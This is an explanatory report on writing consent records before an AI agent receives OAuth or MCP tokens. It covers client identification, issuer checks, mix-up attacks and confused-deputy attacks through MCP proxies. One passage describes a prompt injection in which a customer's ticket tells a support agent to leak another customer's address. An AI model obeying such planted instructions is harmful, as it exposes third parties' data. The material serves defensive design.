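# Consent records for AI agent integrations: what to write down before an agent gets a token

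## How an AI agent gets access to a service

A consent record is a written decision to give a named program specified access to a named service, for a stated purpose and length of time. Here the program is an AI agent, which is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other services, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a ticket system. An agent needs a credential to use these services. The credential is usually a token, a string that the agent's program sends with each request. Some system has to issue it, and what a good record should contain depends on how that system works and how it can fail.

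### OAuth and its four roles

The standard procedure for issuing such tokens is OAuth, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Before OAuth, people who wanted one program to use their account on another used to give that program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The program had to store the password, typically in clear text, and got far more access than it needed. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any of these programs exposed everything the password protected.

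Hardt's example was a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. Under OAuth, the owner signs in at a server that the photo site trusts, without revealing their password to the printing service. That server then gives the printing service its own token, which limits what the service can access and for how long.

Four parties take part, and Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a successor text that was still a draft in September 2026, keep the same four. Take a company that wants an AI support assistant to work in its ticket system:

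| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Owns the data or account that the program wants to reach | The company, through the employee who signs in |
| Client | Asks for a token and uses it | The support assistant, client ID `https://assistant.example/client.json` |
| Server (in OAuth, "resource server") | Accepts the token and gives access to data or actions | The ticket service, at `https://mcp.tickets.example/support` |
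| Authorization server | Identifies the user, obtains consent and issues tokens | The sign-in system that the ticket service trusts |

The assistant requests two scopes, `tickets:read` and `replies:draft`. A scope is a named permission attached to a token. OAuth defines no scopes, so the ticket service decides what these names mean. Sending a reply requires a person. The company approves the connection on 1 September 2026 for 90 days, to 30 November, and each access token lasts 60 minutes.

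The resource owner is the easiest of the four roles to overlook. As Dissanayaka (2026) observes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, the person who clicks "Approve" and the app that makes the call feel like a single actor in ordinary software. An agent separates the two. The support assistant owns no tickets, and its token carries authority delegated by the company.

### What MCP adds

OAuth leaves several practical details open, such as how a client finds the right authorization server for a service it hasn't used before. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, specifies many of these details. An MCP server publishes a list of actions an agent may call, each with a name, a description and an input format. The application the user sees contains an MCP client, which communicates with the server.

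Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first release did not require authentication for remote servers. The March 2025 revision added OAuth, and the current revision dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits at more than 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year.

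The MCP client is the OAuth client, and the MCP server is the OAuth resource server. The authorization server may be part of the same service as the MCP server or belong to someone else.

### One connection, step by step

On 1 September the assistant has no token and has never contacted the ticket server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the page of the current revision that governs the procedure, the first exchange ends in a refusal. The assistant sends its request without a token, and the server returns an error with directions attached:

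```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.tickets.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/support",
  scope="tickets:read replies:draft"
```

The address leads to a short public file where the ticket service lists the authorization servers it trusts, and the last line names the scopes the request needs. The assistant fetches the file, picks an authorization server, and fetches a second file from that server with the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens. Nobody has to configure this by hand. The assistant also doesn't have to guess where to go for permission, which matters because someone can misdirect an agent that guesses.

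Next, the assistant identifies itself with a client ID that is a web address. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) rules for such IDs, the authorization server should fetch the document at that address and must check that the client ID in the document matches the address exactly.

The assistant then opens a link to the authorization server in the employee's browser. The link includes the client ID, the scopes and the resource value, which is the exact web address of the server the token is for. It also includes a hash (a scrambled form) of a random secret that the assistant has just generated and has not shared.

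The employee signs in, sees a consent screen listing what the support assistant would be allowed to do, and clicks "Allow". How much that screen explains depends on whoever runs the authorization server. MCP does not cover how that server works internally, and the OAuth draft by Hardt and colleagues does not cover most of the interaction between the server and the resource owner, who is the employee here. The draft does not require the server to ask for consent. Before sending the owner back to the client, the server "may request the resource owner's consent or otherwise inform them" of the request. In the 2012 version of OAuth, the server obtained authorization at this point.

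Once the employee has agreed, the authorization server holds a grant, the standing permission from which it issues tokens. (OAuth texts also use "grant" for the credentials that represent this permission.) The server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, a temporary credential that cannot be used to access the ticket system. The assistant then sends the code and the secret it kept directly to the authorization server in exchange for tokens. Someone who copied the code from the browser could not exchange it without the secret.

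The reply contains an access token, the credential that the assistant will present to the ticket server. In the example it lasts 60 minutes, matching the 3,600 seconds in the sample reply in *Understanding Authorization in MCP*, the Model Context Protocol project's tutorial. The reply may also contain a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used only to get new access tokens from the authorization server without asking the user again. The assistant never sends the refresh token to the ticket server. The authorization server determines whether to issue a refresh token and how long it lasts.

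Now the assistant repeats its original request with the access token in the header. The ticket server checks that the token has not expired and that the authorization server issued it only for the ticket server, then returns the tickets. Every later request must also carry the token, because Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines MCP as stateless, which means the server handles each request independently. The token is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it just as the assistant does.

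### The last human decision

Clicking "Allow" is the last decision a person has to make. When the first access token expires, the ticket server returns another 401, and the assistant sends its refresh token to the authorization server, which issues a new access token with the same scopes or narrower ones without opening a browser. An assistant that worked around the clock for 90 days would use 2,160 access tokens, all authorized by one click on 1 September.

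The authorization server can refuse a refresh, for instance because the owner has withdrawn access, but this is software applying rules that somebody set earlier. Between refreshes there may be no policy check at all. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a simplification, and it is one for the people who run large services, because the authorization server evaluates the policy when it creates a token and the server that receives the token only has to validate it. The receiving server can still apply its own rules to each call, as Dissanayaka notes, though OAuth does not depend on it. This arrangement becomes a problem when the agent's circumstances change, because a token's contents stay fixed once it is issued, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out.

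A person may be asked for consent again in two ways. If the assistant attempts something outside its scopes, the ticket server should return a 403 error naming the missing scope, and the assistant can then ask the authorization server for more access. The application that hosts the agent may also show a prompt before a tool runs, typically with the choices "Allow Once" and "Always Allow". This prompt is meant to supplement one-time consent, but "Always Allow" turns it into another one-time consent. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a financial report, where a user who picks "Always Allow" silently approves every future email from that tool, to any recipient and with any attachment.

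### Why agents strain this arrangement

One-time consent suits the photo printer because the owner can picture the service fetching some photos and printing them. Picturing what an agent will do is much harder because of how it selects its actions.

Conventional software acts on button clicks and form entries. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats these as clear and auditable evidence of what the user wanted. An agent has to infer the limits of its authority from loose instructions, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. There is also more between the instruction and the action, including planning steps, retrieved documents, the output of earlier tools, work passed to other agents, and arguments written by the model itself (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). Dissanayaka points out that OAuth captures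 consent once, but the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the person never specifically pictured.

The employee who clicked "Allow" for the support assistant had late deliveries and refund questions in mind. In October, a customer pastes an instruction into a ticket to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. The assistant reads the instruction because its job is to read tickets. If the model follows it, the assistant sends the ticket server a request with a valid token. OAuth would still be working as designed, because the token's scope, `tickets:read`, does not limit the assistant to the ticket it is answering.

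An agent can spread data further than anyone agreed to, even when it does nothing wrong. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a restaurant. The agent gives the user's address to the first restaurant it tries. When that booking fails, the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one still has the address.

Agents can also hand work to other agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judge in *AI Identity* that OAuth 2.0 handles a single handover of authority from an owner to a client well, but cannot track a chain of handovers. They add that a credential that proves what an agent is, whatever its format, cannot guarantee what the agent will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

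South finds that OAuth works well when an agent stays within one organization's systems and the user is present while it works. Problems arise when the agent crosses between organizations, or acts hours or days after the instruction. At least one of these conditions applies to the support assistant, since it will still be answering tickets twelve weeks after the employee closed the browser.

Asking users for consent more often would probably make matters worse. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* compares these requests to cookie banners, which trained people to click without reading. If people decide only rarely, each decision has to cover more than a consent screen usually does.

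### Connections with no consent screen

Some agents get access without anyone seeing a consent screen. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the OAuth procedure applies only to servers that a client reaches over the web. Many MCP servers are local programs that the AI application starts on the user's own machine. Under the MCP specification, such a server should take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings of the machine it runs on. In practice, the credential can be a key that a developer pasted into a configuration file months ago.

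Remote servers often skip the screen as well. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported finding 7,973 live remote MCP servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication, 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed token or key, and only 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Most of the sampled open servers looked like tests or demonstrations, so the first figure is less serious than it sounds. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 customer records, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

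OAuth also lets a client get a token without involving a user. The client presents its own credentials, and the authorization server issues a token based on an authorization that someone arranged beforehand. Background software normally runs this way, and an agent can too, but nobody is asked for consent during the flow. With a fixed key, there may not even be a grant to look up. If the support assistant used such a key with the ticket service, the only record of the 1 September decision, with its two scopes and 90 days, would be whatever the company had written down.

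## What a consent record is and why to write it before the token

In OAuth's terms, a consent record covers one client's access to one server, and somebody has to write it before the authorization server issues a token. It can be a ticket, a database row or a signed file. The timing matters more than the format, because a record written after the token is issued can only describe access the agent already has.

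Other things hold traces of the same decision, and people easily mistake them for the record:

| Item | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Consent screen | The request, as one person sees it for a few seconds | Who answers for the connection afterwards |
| Grant | The permission from which the authorization server issues tokens | The reasons for it, and any condition that software does not check |
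| Token | What the client may do at a server until the token expires | The task |
| Client registration | The client's name, ID and return addresses | Whether anyone has approved a connection |
| Audit log | What happened | What was supposed to happen |
| Receipt | A copy of the terms, for the person who consented | The organization's own reasoning |

The grant is the easiest of these to confuse with the record because both last for months, both list scopes, and an administrator can usually look up either one. But the grant is a setting in a running system. Deleting it stops the assistant from getting more tokens, while deleting the record doesn't affect access. The grant also doesn't show what the access is for, so the support assistant's grant would look the same whether the company wanted it to draft refund replies or search old tickets for sales leads.

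### Approval by the organization, consent by the owner

An organization's approval allows a client to connect to a service, while a resource owner's consent allows it to use a particular account or set of data. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal from July, also distinguishes the "Subject", the user the agent works for, from the "Approver", the one person accountable for the approval. They are the same person when someone connects their own account. When an administrator approves for somebody else, the authorization server must check that the administrator is authorized to do so, and the approval screen must name the person whose access the administrator is approving.

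An agent that reads employees' mailboxes needs two decisions. The company decides whether the program is acceptable, since one employee cannot vet a vendor for everyone, and each employee then consents for their own mailbox. A freelancer who connects a personal calendar makes both decisions at once. A background program that gets tokens with its own credentials has no data owner present to consent, so the organization's approval is the only human decision.

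The support assistant also needs both. If the employee who clicks "Allow" has no authority over the ticket system, the click is valid under OAuth but doesn't mean the company has approved the connection. Someone with that authority should approve it first, and the record should name them.

Neither decision substitutes for the consent of the customers whose names and addresses appear in the tickets. Data protection law determines whether their consent is needed, and companies often rely on a different legal basis.

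### The minimum fields

No standard specifies what a consent record for an agent must contain. The fields below are a minimum, and each one records something that somebody will need to know later, usually quickly.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What job does the agent need this access for? |
| Accountable owner | Who answers for the connection while it exists? |
| Client | Which program will request and hold the tokens? |
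| Server | Which service will accept them, and who runs it? |
| Resource | For which exact web address are the tokens valid? |
| Scopes, with reasons | What may the client do, and why does the job need each permission? |
| Human gates | Where must the agent stop until a named person or role approves? |
| Expiry | When does the approval end if nobody renews it? |
| Revocation | Who can withdraw it early, and how? |
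| Review triggers | Which events reopen the decision before it expires? |
| Approver and date | Who decided, and when? |

The owner and the approver can be the same person, but the approver decides once, while the owner has to notice when something changes weeks later.

*AI Agent Approval Prompts Are Not Authorization*, a personal blog post by Crosley, proposes a longer list of fourteen fields, including the tool's arguments, the result and a pointer to the rollback plan. That level of detail suits approval of a single action, such as publishing a page, but a consent record covers a connection that may carry thousands of actions, most of them unknown when someone signs the record.

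### Precedents in privacy law and banking

Organizations that handle personal data have faced a similar problem for years. Under Article 7(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that relies on consent to process someone's data must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. The article doesn't specify a format, but the organization needs some kind of record even if every user clicked "I agree".

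In 2018, the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, published a specification for a consent receipt, a copy of the terms that the person can keep. ISO/IEC TS 27560, *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023), covers both the organization's record and the receipt. It concerns consent that organizations obtain before they collect and process personal data, so the order matches the one recommended here. Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024), in *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA*, compared the specification with GDPR's requirements and used it to build machine-readable records and receipts. ISO/IEC was revising the specification in July 2026.

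The same idea can be used for an agent's record, but it fits only partly because TS 27560 is about people and their personal data. An agent that restarts build servers may touch no personal data, and its connection still deserves a record.

UK open banking comes closer, because it ties the record to OAuth. It lets bank customers share account data with other companies' apps. Open Banking UK's *Account and Transaction API Profile* sets out the order of steps, here for a budgeting app:

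1. The customer agrees in the app to share certain data.
2. The app uses its own credentials to get a token. This token opens only the part of the bank's system where apps register consents.
3. The app registers a consent object. It lists the kinds of data, the period of transactions covered and, optionally, an expiry date. The bank returns an ID and marks the consent as awaiting authorization.
4. The customer signs in at the bank, which shows the registered terms. The customer chooses the accounts and accepts or rejects the terms as a whole.
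5. The bank marks the consent as authorized, and the app exchanges a code for a token that reaches the accounts.

A token does exist before the consent object, but it cannot reach any account data. The bank treats the registered object as a claim about what the customer agreed to, and checks it with the customer before giving the app anything more. The bank is not allowed to change the expiry date, because a different date could make it a different consent.

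Afterwards the consent object stays at the bank with a status, which Open Banking UK's *Account Access Consents* limits to five values: awaiting authorization, authorized, rejected, cancelled or expired. Anyone with access can see where a consent stands without piecing it together from logs. The object does not record a purpose, so a budgeting app and a lender could register identical permissions and dates, and the bank's copy would not show which was which. The expiry date is optional, and leaving it blank makes the permission open-ended. An agent's record should include both a purpose and an expiry date.

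### Two current proposals for agents

*Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* (McGuinness, June 2026) proposes making the approved task an object in OAuth itself. The agent's program sends the authorization server a structured description of the task, with a goal, constraints and an end date. The server works out which permissions the task needs, and a person reviews the task and those permissions together. If the person approves, the server stores a "Mission" that every later token refers to.

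The server also computes three hashes, each of which stops matching if anyone later edits the text it covers. One covers the approved intent, one the effective authority (the permissions the server derived), and one the consent disclosure, including its language, template version and notices. Because the hashes are separate, an auditor can check each part independently and could find, for example, that somebody has widened the stored permissions but left the stored task intact.

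The July draft keeps the hashes of the intent and the authority and moves the disclosure hash to an optional companion document. McGuinness acknowledges that a faulty or malicious screen could then show the approver a narrower task than the one the server records, and the remaining hashes would not reveal the difference. Restoring the disclosure hash would help only partly, since it covers the disclosure the server recorded, not what the screen displayed, and no hash can prove that the approver understood what they saw.

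The proposal adds a link between a written record and the tokens. The authorization server issues and refreshes tokens only while the Mission is active, so revoking the Mission stops both. McGuinness uses "consent record" more narrowly than this report does, to mean proof that an approval took place, and objects that such proof does not govern the work that follows. That criticism is fair if nobody opens the record again.

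The support assistant would fit awkwardly, though. McGuinness recommends one Mission per concrete task and advises against a broad standing one, but the assistant would spend 90 days answering whatever arrives. The draft's record has no fields for review triggers or for an owner after approval, and the draft leaves a pending-human-approval state to future work. The draft is also one person's proposal and expires in January 2027 unless someone renews it.

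MCP already requires something much smaller, in one situation. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers proxy servers that connect many MCP clients to another company's service, using the proxy's own client ID for all of them. Suppose a user approves the proxy once, and the other company's authorization server sets a cookie so that it can skip the consent screen next time. An attacker then registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the cookie makes the authorization server skip the consent screen. The proxy then sends the attacker's client a code that it can exchange for a token, although the user consented only to a different client.

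To defend against this, the proxy must keep a registry of the client IDs each user has approved and check it before sending the user on to the other company. If a client is new, the proxy must first show its own consent page with the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the tokens. The registry has much less in it than a consent record, since it needs no purpose, owner or end date. It can still prevent token theft because the proxy checks it before a token is issued, whereas a log of the same client IDs written afterwards could only record the theft.

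### The argument for writing it first

The case for the record can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A token does not state its purpose.
2. The person at the consent screen often lacks the facts to judge the request.
3. Nobody can judge a later change without a written baseline to compare it with.
4. The baseline therefore has to exist before the token does.

The claim about tokens holds even for more detailed ones. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client ask for access to, say, one folder instead of all documents. McGuinness points out that this still describes the authority and not the task it serves, and that two tokens issued for the same task share no reference to it. A token can therefore remain valid after the reason for it has gone, when, in the July draft's words, "the work it authorizes has quietly become unauthorized". *Authorization Evidence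 and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding cryptographic proof of the user's confirmation to the token. But every server that receives a token may be able to read its contents, and these servers often have no need for a company's reasons for a connection.

Crosley argues that an agent may have read files, planned a sequence of steps and filled in arguments before it asks for approval, while the prompt shows only the last step. When an employee first connects an agent, the missing facts are more basic. The page shows the assistant's name and two scopes, but it is unlikely to explain whether `replies:draft` also allows sending a reply, whether anyone has checked the vendor, or who will deal with the connection on 30 November. Somebody with an hour and the documentation can find this out beforehand. The case for doing so is weaker when developers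 connect a tool they wrote themselves, because they may know more about it than any reviewer.

The missing baseline matters most when things change over time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes an assistant that prepares a report for a named recipient. By the time the message leaves the queue, the contact may have changed or someone may have withdrawn the approval. The support assistant could face a similar problem more slowly. Suppose that in October the ticket service extends `tickets:read` to attachments, and some customers have attached copies of their passports. The token still works and the scope has the same name. If the record gives the reason for the scope as "read the customer's question in order to draft a reply", the owner can see that reading passports goes beyond it. Without that sentence, the owner has to guess what colleagues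 intended in September, and the easiest guess is that they intended whatever the agent does now.

The third premise is a little overstated. The grant and the server's logs can usually show which client had which scopes and when, but they can't show why it had them or what the approver had ruled out.

A record copied from the grant cannot show that the grant was too broad. Suppose the assistant also requests a third scope, `replies:send`, and the employee clicks "Allow". A record written the next day would list three scopes and look complete. An employee who had written down two scopes the day before would see three on the screen and have a reason to stop. Writing the record late also leaves the token unrecorded while it works, and 60 minutes is long enough to copy a great many tickets.

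### Three objections

Some of this is paperwork, but a script can fill in much of the record by copying the client ID, the resource value and the scopes from the authorization request. People have to supply the purpose, the reasons, the gates and the names, once per connection rather than once per token. The effort should match the risk. One line per field is plenty for a read-only connection to test data that ends the same afternoon. The main danger is that people fill in the fields by rote, and the company completes the form without deciding whether the agent should have the access. A reason such as "needed for the integration" is a good sign that this has happened.

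A more practical worry is that a slow approval process holds up useful tools and pushes people towards unapproved ones. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the first half of this worry. It models a platform that can veto its users' agents at will, and finds that users and agent providers invest less because the platform might shut them out. Its preferred alternative is a rule that the platform cannot arbitrarily refuse access to an agent that meets verifiable requirements, such as explicit authorization and revocability. The model concerns platforms, not employers, and its simulations are illustrative, so it offers little evidence of how large the effect would be inside a company. The remedy still applies there, because staff have less reason to go around the process if they know the fields in advance and a complete record for a low-risk connection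 is approved quickly. An administrator can also find people who do go around it by comparing the grants on the authorization server with the records and looking into any grant that has none.

The most serious objection is that a consent record changes nothing unless a system enforces it, because a misdirected agent won't check it. In UK open banking, the bank must refuse any request outside the permissions in the consent object. By default, no system has to enforce an agent's record in this way. Its limits depend on different parties, and no software enforces its purpose. In the example, the ticket server can enforce the two scopes and reject tokens meant for another address. The authorization server can stop refreshing tokens after 30 November if somebody sets that date there. The rule that a person must send each reply holds if `replies:draft` cannot send, or if the program that hosts the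 assistant stops and asks for approval.

McGuinness faces the same problem and lists who enforces each limit in a Mission and what happens when that party is missing. For instance, a server that understands only scopes will ignore a finer limit such as a maximum payment. The draft advises authorization servers to make clear to approvers which limits the deployment enforces, so that nobody consents to one "that binds nowhere". A consent record should likewise name the enforcing system beside each limit, or "nobody" if there is none. An approver who reads "nobody" next to the rule on sending replies may well refuse.

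So the objection is right about unenforced limits, but the record is still useful during an incident because it shows who the owner is, what access to withdraw and how to withdraw it. It cannot stop the assistant from following an instruction planted in a ticket. McGuinness's Missions would not reliably stop that either, since they control which tokens the server issues, not what the agent does with them. For agents that take consequential actions on their own, the draft calls for a separate layer that checks each such action as it happens.

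## Identifying the client and the server

The employee who connects the support assistant sees its name on a consent screen, but any program can use that name. In *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, Parecki (2026) gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake "Acme Wallet" with the real wallet's name and logo. The authorization server gives the two programs different IDs but shows users the same consent screen for both.

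Server names are no more reliable. Docker sells a gateway that stands between agents and MCP servers, and developers choose a server's name when they register it there. Docker's *MCP access policies* therefore recommends approving the name and the server's web address together. Otherwise a developer could register a different server under the approved name, or the approved server under a second name that the rules don't cover.

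### Fields that someone can check

A record can keep the names for readability, but it also needs these fields. It should also list the server's exact web address as the resource value.

| Party | Field | Entry for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Client ID | `https://assistant.example/client.json` |
| Client | Registration method | Client ID Metadata Document |
| Client | Redirect addresses | `https://assistant.example/callback` |
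| Client | Publisher | Legal name of the vendor that owns `assistant.example` |
| Client | Internal owner | The head of customer support, by name |
| Server | Operator | Legal name of the company that runs the ticket service |
| Server | Authorization server issuer | `https://login.tickets.example` |
| Server | Version | 4.2 |
| Server | Hash of tool definitions | `sha256:9f2c…` |

Whoever fills in the client ID should copy it exactly. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a draft standard for client IDs that are web addresses, requires authorization servers to compare these IDs character by character. If `:443` were added after `assistant.example`, the address would still take a browser to the same place, but an authorization server would treat it as a different client.

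A redirect address is where the authorization server sends the browser with the authorization code after the user approves. It matters because it shows who will receive the code, regardless of the name shown on the screen.

The OAuth exchange doesn't reliably establish who published the client. A client may link to a website, but Parecki and Smith forbid authorization servers from requiring that the website share a domain with the client ID, since companies often host the two separately. A malicious client can therefore link to an honest company's home page. The buyer has to confirm the publisher another way, such as by asking a known contact at the vendor for the client ID.

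### Three ways to get a client ID

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) says a client should first try an ID arranged beforehand, then a Client ID Metadata Document, then dynamic registration. If none of these works, the client asks the user to type in the details.

In pre-registration, a developer or administrator signs up with the authorization server's operator, enters the client's name and redirect addresses, and receives an ID. This shows that the operator dealt with somebody who took responsibility for the client, though how reliable that evidence is depends on the checks at sign-up. The ID is easy to copy, so the client also needs a secret or a key to show that a request came from it.

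Pre-registration is impractical when clients and servers don't know about each other. Carleton and Parecki (2025) proposed the second method for MCP in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, noting that a server may not exist yet when the client ships.

**Client ID Metadata Documents.** The client's publisher puts a short file on the web, and the file's address is the client ID. The support assistant's file could look like this:

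```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Support Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["private_key_jwt"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://assistant.example/keys.json"
}
```

MCP requires the first three entries. The other two are optional and mean that the assistant signs its token requests with a private key. The authorization server checks each signature using a public key at the last address.

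The file proves that whoever controls its address chose the redirect addresses it lists. If an attacker sends the assistant's client ID with a different redirect address, the authorization server must reject the request because that address isn't in the file. The key also lets the server verify that the token request came from someone who holds the matching private key.

It doesn't prove that the domain's owner is honest. The name is still whatever the client's publisher typed, and an attacker can buy `assistant-login.example` and host a valid file there. WorkOS's *How an MCP client should tell your OAuth server who it is* (2026) says that "domain control is not reputation". WorkOS sells authorization software and uses the post to promote its own protocol, but Parecki, who co-wrote the draft standard, likewise concedes that a server that accepts every address without any policy on domains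 is about as exposed to impersonation as one that uses dynamic registration.

The draft suggests that an authorization server could show an extra warning to the first 100 users of a client, check how recently the domain was registered, or keep a list of trusted domains. The server should also show the hostname of the client ID on the consent screen.

The publisher keeps the identity only while it controls the address. If the vendor lets `assistant.example` lapse, the next owner of the domain can take over the assistant's identity. The publisher can also edit the file at any time, so it makes sense to keep a dated copy with the record.

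In **dynamic registration**, the client sends its name, logo and redirect addresses to the authorization server, which immediately returns an ID. Anyone can register this way, and the server cannot check the information it receives, so the ID proves only that some program sent a registration request. South objects that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or organization.

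These IDs also make poor entries in a record because they don't last, and a recorded ID may match no registration a month later. Authorization servers delete old registrations to save space, and a client can't check whether its registration still exists before it sends the user to sign in. Parecki explains that clients tend to register again at every login to avoid leaving users at an error page.

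The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated dynamic registration in its revision of 28 July 2026. Dynamic registration still works and will not be removed before the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. WorkOS argues that it is often still the right choice inside a closed company network, because it gives the authorization server a list of every client that ever connected. The list is useful for an audit, though repeated registrations would fill it with duplicates.

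| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The operator dealt with someone responsible for the client | How well the operator checked them, and who is using the ID now |
| Client ID Metadata Document | The owner of a web address published these redirect addresses | Whether the owner is honest |
| Dynamic registration | A program sent a registration request | Who sent it |

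The best arrangement for a consent record combines the first two. An administrator enters the client's web address at the authorization server in advance, and the client then presents that address as it would anywhere else. Parecki and Smith expect this to be common in companies. The company can write the client ID into the record before any employee starts the client. With dynamic registration, the ID doesn't exist until the client registers itself, so the company can record only the publisher and the expected redirect addresses beforehand.

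### Checking the issuer

An authorization server's issuer is the web address that identifies it. A pre-registered or dynamically registered client ID identifies a client only when paired with the issuer, because `client-4821` could be the support assistant at one authorization server and an unrelated program at another. MCP forbids clients from reusing these credentials with a different issuer. A client ID from a metadata document works at any authorization server that supports such documents.

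The issuer also matters because an agent may deal with many authorization servers, and one of them may be hostile. Suppose the assistant also connects to a translation service whose authorization server belongs to an attacker. The attacker can then try what security specialists call a mix-up attack:

1. The assistant opens the attacker's sign-in link, and the attacker forwards the browser to the ticket service's authorization server.
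2. The employee signs in there and approves, and the ticket service's authorization server returns a genuine code to the assistant.
3. The assistant started this sign-in with the attacker's server, so it sends the code there, along with the secret that was supposed to protect it.

The Model Context Protocol requires a client to record the issuer before it opens the browser. The authorization server should include its issuer in the response, and the client must check that the two match exactly before it sends the authorization code anywhere. In the example, the assistant would have recorded the translation service's issuer but received `https://login.tickets.example`, so it would stop.

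The defence doesn't cover authorization servers that neither send their issuer nor advertise that they do, because the client then proceeds without a check. MCP only recommends that servers send the issuer, though a future revision is expected to require it, and Parecki and Smith's draft already does. Tabata (2026) acknowledges in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of this is new to OAuth, but considers it more important in MCP because a single client may use many servers run by different organizations.

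The consent record adds a second comparison. The client finds the issuer by following a file on the MCP server, minutes before the employee signs in. If somebody has tampered with that file, the issuer the client noted and the one returned can match and both be wrong. Someone could detect the substitution by comparing the issuer in use with the one in the consent record, which a person confirmed with the ticket service in August.

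### Version and tool definitions

The version number helps people discuss a server, but an operator can change what a tool does without changing the number. A hash of the tool definitions is harder to leave out of date. The agent's model reads each tool's name, description and input format to decide what to call, so an edited description can change the agent's behaviour even if the address and scopes stay the same. The company can compute the hash from the complete tool list like this:

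```python
tools = sorted(tool_list, key=lambda t: t["name"])
text = json.dumps(tools, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
digest = hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The first two lines put the tools and their entries in a fixed order and remove stray spaces, because otherwise the same definitions could produce different hashes. The current MCP revision helps a little, since servers now return their lists in a deterministic order, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The responses also include hints on how long to cache them. A server may vary these hints, so the hash should cover only the definitions. If the server offers different tools to different users, anyone repeating the calculation needs an account with the same access.

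The hash should include the labels a server attaches to its tools, such as one that marks a tool as read-only. Docker warns that servers supply these labels themselves and that they are advisory. For the same reason, a matching hash shows only that the published definitions are the same. The operator can still rewrite the code behind `draft_reply` so that it sends the reply, and the hash would not change. (A changed hash is one of the events that should reopen the review.)

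### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. One example is an MCP proxy that lets a malicious client benefit from an earlier consent. Such proxies often need one fixed client ID for all their clients because the third-party authorization server doesn't accept dynamic registration.

Suppose the ticket server is a proxy for a customer database that another company runs. The employee approves the support assistant in September. In October, an attacker registers a client with the proxy, also calls it "Support Assistant", and gets the employee to click a link.

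| | September: the assistant | October: the attacker's client |
|---|---|---|
| Client ID at the proxy | `https://assistant.example/client.json` | `x7f3a9` |
| Client ID at the database company | `ticket-proxy` | `ticket-proxy` |
| Database company's consent screen | Shown | Skipped, because of a cookie from September |
| Where the proxy sends its code | `https://assistant.example/callback` | `https://attacker.example/callback` |

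The database company's authorization server receives the same client ID both times, so it can't tell that a different client is behind the second request. Its cookie is accurate, since the employee did accept `ticket-proxy`. Only the proxy receives both clients' IDs, so only the proxy can tell the requests apart, and only if it stored September's decision under the assistant's client ID. If it had stored "this employee has consented", the proxy would let the October request through.

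This is why the proxy's registry of approvals has to list client IDs. Model Context Protocol also requires proxies to tie any consent cookie to a specific client ID. Parecki and Smith add that an authorization server must tie a remembered decision to at least the pair of client and resource. Otherwise, approval of the assistant for the ticket server could carry over to a payroll server that uses the same authorization server.

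The consent page that the proxy must show for a new client helps only a little here, because the name is the same and the scopes can be too. The employee's only visible clue is `attacker.example` in the redirect address, and they have to know the correct address to recognize that this one is wrong.

MCP also sets rules to stop an attacker from getting around the page:

- Other websites must not be able to embed the page invisibly and trick the user into clicking "Allow", or submit the approval without the user.
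- The redirect address in the request must match the registered one exactly, without wildcards.
- The proxy must wait until the user approves before it sets the cookie that links the browser to the request. An attacker could otherwise craft a link that skips the page.

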